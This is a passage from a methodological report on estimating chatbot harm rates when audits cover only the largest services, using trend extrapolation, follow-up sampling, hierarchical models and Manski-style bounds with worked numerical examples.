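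An auditor can test calibration on two services in the sample by reweighting the first service's conversations to match the second's purposes, languages and user ages, then comparing the predicted harm rate with the second's measured rate. The prediction would probably be wrong for some pairs. When Liao and colleagues gave several products the same simulated users in crisis, Grok behaved harmfully in most conversations and Claude in few, so no reweighting of those users could have predicted one product's harm rate from the other's. An auditor shouldn't trust calibration for a small companion app if it can't predict one large service's harm rate from another's.

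### Extend the trend with size

An auditor who has data on both large and middling chatbots can see how the harm rate changes with size and extend the trend to the small ones. A simple model is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

$$\ln r=a+b\ln s,$$

where $r$ is the harm rate and $s$ is the average number of conversations per chatbot. In the invented market, the large chatbots have 160 million conversations a month each and a rate of 20 per million. The middling ones have about 1.58 million each and a rate of 60. The slope is

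$$b=\frac{\ln(60/20)}{\ln(1.58/160)}\approx-0.238,$$

so the rate rises by about 73% each time size falls by a factor of ten. The small chatbots average about 56,000 conversations, and the line predicts a rate of

$$60\times\left(\frac{1{,}580{,}000}{56{,}000}\right)^{0.238}\approx 133$$

per million. Weighted by use, the whole market's rate would be $0.8\times20+0.15\times60+0.05\times133$, or about 32 per million. Without the trend, the large and middling chatbots together would give 26, so the line removes more than half of the error. It still underestimates the small chatbots' true rate of 200 by a third, because the rate rises faster at the lower end.

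The auditor needs at least three size classes, because a line through two points always fits perfectly and so can't reveal this problem. The auditor should set aside the smallest class and predict its rate from the others. Suppose the 95 middling chatbots now fall into two groups. The 15 biggest have 6 million conversations each and a rate of 44, and the other 80 have 750,000 each and a rate of 84. A line through the large chatbots and the upper middling ones predicts 72 for the lower middling ones, which is too low and suggests that the trend gets steeper as chatbots get smaller. A new line through the two middling groups predicts 189 for the small chatbots and about 34 for the whole market.

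Hiding the smallest observed class is a harder test than hiding one between two others, and it is closer to what the auditor needs to do. But the test covers only an eightfold difference in size, while the small chatbots are 13.5 times smaller than the lower middling ones.

The test would also need roughly 700 observed harms in each of the three groups to distinguish 72 from 84 reliably. The auditor found only about 156 harms in total in the previous section's stratified sample of 3 million conversations. If the auditor fitted the original line to the 39 harms from large chatbots and the 38 from middling ones in that sample, the 95% interval for the small chatbots would run from about 73 to 241 per million, even if the line had the right shape.

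Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) studied deaths within 30 days of admission to American hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. For all three conditions, hospitals that treated more patients had lower death rates, up to a threshold above which more patients made no further difference. Researchers with data only from hospitals above that threshold would see a flat trend and wrongly predict that small hospitals were just as safe.

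### Take a small follow-up sample

An auditor can replace the assumption with data by taking even a small random sample from the excluded group. The harm rate in that sample becomes $r_{out}$ in the earlier formula, $R=c\,r_{in}+(1-c)\,r_{out}$. The formula multiplies any error in $r_{out}$ by $1-c$, the share of use that the original sample missed, so the follow-up sample can be much smaller than the original.

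Suppose the auditor of the invented market has screened 3 million conversations at the five large chatbots and adds 200,000 from the other 995. The added sample would contain about 19 harms. If its conversations come from enough different chatbots to be treated as independent, the standard error of $r_{out}$ is about 22 per million, but it adds only a fifth of that to the error of the overall estimate. The overall estimate averages 35 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 26 to 44, so screening 7% more conversations removes a bias of 15 per million.

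The auditor should compare the follow-up with what the earlier corrections predicted. If post-stratification predicted 95 harms per million in the excluded group and the follow-up finds about that rate, the auditor has some reason to use purpose as a guide in later years. But 19 harms are too few to confirm the prediction, because a true rate of 60 or 140 per million would often give a similar count.

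An old follow-up can be misleading. The excluded chatbots' rate is 4.75 times that of the large ones, and the auditor might assume, as in the second Swedish method, that this ratio will hold next year. If new filters then moved some of the harm from large chatbots to small ones, as in the previous section's example, the old ratio would give 17,500 harms a month instead of the true 33,000. An auditor should repeat the follow-up after any major change in the large services' rules.

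Some operators will also ignore the auditor's request. Greenshtein and Ritov (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function*, discuss surveys that contact people several times and use the number of attempts to learn about those who never respond. Similarly, an auditor may learn something about operators who never agree from those who agree on the third request. The method allows willingness to respond to correlate with the outcome, but only through hidden characteristics of each person. In their employment example, it doesn't allow for people who avoid the survey *because* they are unemployed. An operator that refuses because its logs contain dangerous answers would violate the same assumption.

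This approach can't correct the bias in a strict cut-off sample either. An earlier version, in *Consistent Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Mixing Distribution* (Greenshtein, 2025), relies on conditions under which every kind of unit has some chance of responding, and an operator that nobody contacts has no chance of responding.

### How pooling can hide the effect of size

A follow-up sample gives very noisy rates for individual small chatbots. With 3,900 screened conversations from each, one harm means an observed rate of 256 per million and no harms means a rate of zero. *Hierarchical models* reduce this noise by pulling each deployment's rate towards a common average, and they pull hardest where there are few data. A simple version is

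$$\hat{r}_i=\frac{n_i}{n_i+k}\,r_i+\frac{k}{n_i+k}\,\mu.$$

Here $r_i$ is the observed rate at deployment $i$, $n_i$ is the number of conversations screened there, and $\mu$ is the common average. The number $k$ is larger if the model treats deployments as more alike.

*Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* found that a model related to these reduced the bias from cut-off sampling and had smaller overall errors in small groups than calibration did. That result depends on the model being right for the excluded units too. For a chatbot with no data, $n_i$ is zero and the formula returns $\mu$. If $\mu$ comes only from the large chatbots, the auditor is again assuming that the small ones have the same rate.

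The common average can distort estimates even for chatbots that have data. Suppose $\mu$ is the invented market's overall rate of 35 per million and $k$ is 35,000. Each small chatbot's own data then get a weight of only 10%, and the estimates for the small chatbots average about 52 per million instead of 200. No single chatbot has enough data to reveal this error, but their combined data do. For 100 small chatbots with 390,000 screened conversations in total, the model's estimates imply about 20 harms, while the auditor would have found about 78.

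Hospital Compare is a similar case. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, used this website to publish hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. About 15% of patients died within 30 days. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) report that the median hospital had 79 patients in their data from July 2009 to December 2011. With so few patients, a hospital with a true death rate of 15% could by chance record anything from about 7% to 23%. Medicare's model adjusted for patients' risks, such as age and earlier heart attacks, and pulled each hospital's remaining difference towards a single national average.

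*The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) checked this model against the records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals with few heart attack patients, and adding each hospital's number of patients improved its predictions. George and colleagues conclude that the website's finding that small hospitals were about average was a mistake. The model had assumed this, and no single small hospital had enough data to contradict the assumption, but the small hospitals' combined death rate was clearly above the national average.

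Their remedy was to let the average depend on size:

$$\mu_h=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\ln(v_h+1),$$

where $v_h$ is the number of heart attack patients at hospital $h$ and $\mu_h$ is on the log-odds scale. Small hospitals are then pulled towards the average for other small hospitals. If size made no difference, $\gamma_1$ would be zero and the model would reduce to Medicare's. The estimate was −0.106, with a 95% interval of −0.116 to −0.096. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would therefore have about 28% higher odds of death for the same patient.

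The versions that included size also predicted deaths better in six months of data that George and colleagues had held back. When they fitted a curve instead of a straight line, their estimates for the smallest hospitals rose further, so the straight line had been too low for them, as in the invented market. They don't claim that small size causes the extra deaths.

Glance (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, reports that a white paper commissioned by Medicare's administrators and a committee of statistical societies later cited Silber and colleagues' criticism. The white paper recommended that developers of such ratings consider pulling hospitals' estimates towards more suitable averages.

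An auditor of AI deployments should model average harm by deployment size and purpose, then add up the predictions for the small deployments and compare the total with the harms found there. A size-based average can still be unfair to a careful small operator, whose rating would depend mostly on other companies' chatbots. That is a good reason not to publish the estimates as ratings of individual operators, but it doesn't make the group total less accurate.

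## Bound the error when it cannot be corrected

If an auditor has no follow-up sample and no good reason to trust a correction based on purpose or size, they can report a range instead of a single number. The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach, called *partial identification*, in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that a quantity is partially identified if the data and the stated assumptions narrow it to a set of possible values, but not to one value.

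The auditor starts with the full range of values that the data allow, then adds one assumption at a time and reports how far each one narrows the range. This order is used because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." A reader who rejects the last assumption can use the range reported before it was added.

### From no assumptions to a usable range

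If the excluded group's harm rate lies between $L$ and $U$, the error formula gives limits on the per-use rate:

$$c\,r_{in}+(1-c)L \;\le\; R \;\le\; c\,r_{in}+(1-c)U.$$

In the invented market, the five large chatbots have 80% of conversations and 20 harms per million.

| Assumption about the excluded chatbots' rate | Range for the whole market, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 16 to 200,016 |
| At most ten times the observed rate | 16 to 56 |
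| Also no lower than the observed rate | 20 to 56 |

Without any assumption, the excluded conversations could all be harmless or all be harmful. The first cap removes nearly all of that range, and all three ranges contain the true rate of 35.

These ranges treat the observed rate as exact. An auditor who screened 3 million conversations at the large chatbots would have a 95% interval of 15 to 25 for that rate, which widens the last range to between 15 and 70. Screening more conversations would narrow this towards the original 20 to 56, but no further. Uncertain coverage also widens the original range, to between 20 and 92 if coverage could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

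The same sample bounds the per-deployment rate much less tightly, because the five large chatbots are only 0.5% of all chatbots. Applying the same two assumptions to the excluded chatbots' average puts the per-deployment rate between 20 and 199 per million.

### Evidence for the assumptions

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss such bounds for election polls. In their example from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. They suggest that pollsters could justify a narrower range by following up with nonrespondents and comparing the answers with election results. Past differences between answers and results are a good guide only if the political environment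 has stayed stable.

For AI, a small random sample could support the cap. If an auditor found no harms in 15,000 conversations from the excluded chatbots, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that their harm rate is below 200 per million, ten times the observed rate. But at their true average of 95 per million, the auditor would find no harms only about a quarter of the time.

Scripted tests are weaker evidence. The earlier calculation from Brewster and colleagues' results put companion chatbots at about 14 times the general assistants' rate, which is above the cap, but it relied on an assumption about how often crises came up. The cap also applies to the average across the excluded group. If companion chatbots made up half of the excluded use and the rest had the same rate as the large chatbots, that average would be only 7.5 times the observed rate.

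The assumption that the excluded rate is no lower than the observed one has a close precedent in the first months of COVID-19. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) bounded the share of people who had been infected when hardly anyone had been tested. Only about 0.5% of the Illinois population had been tested by 6 April 2020, so the tests alone revealed almost nothing about the infection rate. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. With that assumption and bounds on the tests' accuracy, the infection rate in Illinois was between 0.1% and 51.7%.

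The testing rules gave a reason to expect a difference in that direction. A size threshold for AI gives no such reason, because it selects popular chatbots, whether safe or dangerous. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence for each harm. For self-harm, poor crisis responses at companion apps support the assumption if those apps account for much of the excluded use. For fraud, criminals may prefer the leading models, so the auditor should drop the assumption and report the range 16 to 56.

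An assumption can also fix part of the answer unnoticed. Manski and Molinari assumed that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were in fact infected. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, pointed out that the upper limit on infections could then never fall below 40%, whatever the test results. Stoye instead assumed that the test would detect between 70% and 95% of infected people, a range that medical studies could support directly. This lowered the upper limits considerably. An AI auditor can check for the same problem by setting the observed harm rate to zero in the calculation. A cap of "200 per million" still allows a market rate of up to 40 per million, while a cap of "ten times the observed rate" allows only zero, which a small sample could not justify.

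Auditors can combine ranges from different sources by taking their overlap, as long as the ranges describe the same quantity. Manski gives an example with survival rates of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 among three doctors' patients. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result. In the invented market, if hospital records showed at least 28,000 harms a month, the range of 20 to 56 per million would shrink to 28 to 56.

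### How different the excluded group would have to be

An auditor who can't defend any particular cap can turn the question round and calculate how bad the excluded group would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the true rate is $m$ times the observed rate and the excluded rate is $k$ times the observed rate. Dividing the error formula by $r_{in}$ gives $m=c+(1-c)k$, so

$$k=\frac{m-c}{1-c}.$$

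This is the *tipping point*.

| Coverage | Excluded rate needed to raise the true rate by half | Excluded rate needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 times the observed rate | 3.5 times |
| 80% | 3.5 times | 6 times |
| 95% | 11 times | 21 times |

In the invented market, the excluded rate is 4.75 times the observed one, so the true rate is 1.75 times what the auditor saw. The true rate can't fall below $c$ times the observed rate, so with 80% coverage the sample can overstate harm by at most a quarter, but it can understate harm by much more.

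A factor of 21 is probably unrealistic for ordinary mistakes. It is much more plausible for AI-generated abuse images, because their makers have reason to avoid the services in the sample. The auditor should compare the tipping point with evidence about the particular harm.

### The self-harm estimate under other assumptions

For their national estimate, Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and found that harmful responses to people in crisis had become less common. The recalculation below, done for this report, keeps their user numbers and their figures for ChatGPT but lets the harmful-response rate on other services, $s$, take any value from 0 to 1.

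If OpenAI's share of users fell steadily from 80% to 60% over the two years, ChatGPT accounted for about 75% of the crisis conversations in 2024 and 64% in 2025. Its own harmful-response rate averaged 60% and 34%. The overall rates are then

$$R_{2024}=0.45+0.25\,s_{2024},\qquad R_{2025}=0.22+0.36\,s_{2025}.$$

The overall rate was between 45% and 70% in 2024 and between 22% and 58% in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the rate could have risen, but only if harmful responses on the other services became more common by at least 48 percentage points in one year. If the other services' rate stayed the same, the overall rate fell, whatever that rate was. If those services were already giving harmful responses in more than 52% of crisis conversations in 2024, the overall rate fell even if they gave harmful responses in every crisis conversation in 2025.

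| Assumption about other services | Rate in 2024 | Rate in 2025 | Harmful conversations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ChatGPT (the original estimate) | 60% | 33% | 4 million |
| Stayed at 60% | 60% | 44% | 5.2 million |
| Any harmful-response rate | 45% to 70% | 22% to 58% | 2.6 to 7.0 million |
| Any harmful-response rate, and crisis conversations up to five times as common as on ChatGPT | 22% to 85% | 9% to 83% | 2.6 to 24 million |

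The second row is the most useful alternative, because it assumes that OpenAI's new model brought no improvement at other services. The improvement then shrinks from 27 percentage points to 16, and the 2025 total rises by 30%. The range in the third row is no wider than the uncertainty Mengesha and colleagues had allowed for. Their simulation gave each harm total a 95% range from half to twice the estimate, or 2 to 8 million in 2025.

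The last row also drops the assumption that 0.15% of every service's weekly users have such conversations, and the conclusion about the trend no longer holds. Suppose other services gave harmful responses 80% of the time in both years, but crisis conversations on them were as common as on ChatGPT in the first year and five times as common in the second, perhaps because more teenagers started using companion apps. The overall rate of harmful responses would rise from 65% to 68%, even though ChatGPT had improved and no service had got worse.

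Without a limit on how common these conversations are, the total has no useful upper limit. If every weekly user of the other services had one every week and every response was harmful, the 2025 total would be about 2.9 billion. The direction of the trend therefore depends much more on how often people in crisis use other services than on how those services respond. If Google published an equivalent of OpenAI's 0.15% figure for Gemini, it would probably narrow the range more than further tests of Gemini's answers would.

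### Bounds and E-values for incident data

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using Manski's bounds on incident databases to study whether a failure is more likely to cause harm when a system acts with little human oversight. The bounds would put a range around the measured relationship, and the range would widen with the share of incidents that go unreported. The paper is theoretical, and they don't calculate the range. They leave testing to future work and say that a credible test would need a count of the deployments behind the incidents.

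They also recommend the *E-value*, which measures how easily a hidden common cause could explain an association. If one group's risk is $RR$ times another's, then

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Suppose highly automated systems have three times the reported harm rate of other systems. The E-value is about 5.4, which means that a hidden factor, such as a company's appetite for risk, could explain the whole difference only if it were associated with both automation and harm by risk ratios at least that large. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval too, name the likely hidden factors, and compare the E-value with known associations. If the interval's lower limit were 1.5, the E-value for that limit would be only about 2.4.

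A high E-value can be falsely reassuring for incident data because it accounts for hidden common causes but not for differences in reporting. If harms at highly automated systems were three times as likely to reach the database, that alone would produce the threefold difference. In the earlier six-stage example, reporting differed 11-fold.

Methods for selection bias fit this problem better. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) derives simple limits on the bias that arises when a study covers only part of a population. The limits depend on how strongly the unmeasured causes of selection are related to the measured variables. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends this approach to studies that also have hidden common causes and misclassified data, as most AI incident databases do.

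### Are wide ranges any use?

Many researchers consider such ranges too wide to be worth calculating. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but Cochran later judged the results too large to be useful, according to Manski. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. The objection is even stronger for rare AI harms, because bounding the harm rate between 16 and 200,016 per million adds little to what people knew before the audit.

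Manski replies that a wide range correctly describes what the data and the credible assumptions support, and that a single number would only hide what isn't known. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wider range. This is a convincing argument against false precision, but it doesn't make the first row of the table useful to a regulator. The better defence is that modest assumptions can sometimes settle a question. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed COVID-19 had died by 6 April 2020. Manski and Molinari's range for the death rate among everyone infected was 0.1% to 8.6%, which ruled out the reported figure. By mid-April, Stoye's tighter range also ruled out the popular suggestion that the disease was no deadlier than flu.

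An auditor can also use the width of the range, $(1-c)(U-L)$, to decide what to measure next. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that worst-case bounds improve only with a better kind of data, such as data with fewer missing cases. If the auditor in the invented market adds the 95 middling chatbots, coverage rises to 95% and the observed rate to 26 per million. Under the same two assumptions, the range narrows from 20–56 per million to 26–38 per million.

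The auditor needs to narrow the range of 20 to 56 per million only if the regulator's threshold for acting falls within it. A regulator who would act at any rate above 15 can act now, and one who would act only above 60 can wait. If the threshold is 40, the regulator can't tell from the range whether to act.

For such cases, Manski suggests *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst shortfall, compared with the best option in hindsight, is smallest. Suppose the excluded chatbots cause between 4 and 40 harms per million conversations in the whole market, and a new rule would prevent all of them at a cost equivalent to 15 harms. Adopting the rule would be worse than rejecting it by 11 harms if the true figure is 4, and rejecting it would be worse by 25 if the true figure is 40, so the regulator should adopt it. If the rule's cost were equivalent to 30 harms, the worst shortfall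 would be 26 from adopting it and 10 from rejecting it, so the regulator should reject it. A regulator who considered only the worst outcome would still adopt the rule, because 40 harms are worse than a cost of 30.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the range with different assumptions. The table lists what this requires, with entries for the invented market.

| Item | Example |
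|---|---|
| Population | Conversations with 1,000 public chatbots in one month |
| Quantity | Harmful conversations per million (the per-use rate) |
| Threshold | The five chatbots with the most conversations |
| Coverage | 80% of conversations, 0.5% of chatbots |
| Observed rate | 20 per million, with a 95% interval of 15 to 25 |
| Assumptions | Excluded rate between one and ten times the observed rate, with the evidence for each limit |
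| Range | 20 to 56 per million, or 15 to 70 with sampling error |
| Tipping point | The true rate is double the observed rate if the excluded rate is six times as high |

The report should also give the range with no assumptions, even though that range looks absurd, because it shows how much of the precision comes from the assumptions. If coverage is an estimate, the report should show the result at the lowest and highest plausible coverage. It should treat capability results the same way, stating the date and the assumed lag for open-weight models.

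Sometimes the auditor should decline to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues do so when experts can't agree, or when their plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. For example, they declined to say whether wrongful arrests from facial recognition were becoming more common. Only a few cases were documented each year. Seven US federal agencies had together run about 60,000 searches, but nobody had counted the searches by state and local police.

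Their cutoff is a reasonable default, but no fixed number suits every decision. Whether a range is narrow enough depends on where the regulator's threshold falls, so a threefold range is too wide if it contains the threshold, while even a thousandfold range will do if the threshold lies below it. An auditor should refuse to give a market-wide figure if getting a useful range requires an assumption they can't defend. They can still publish the rate for the five large chatbots, labelled as such, and the minimum of 16 per million for the whole market, which requires no assumption about the rest.
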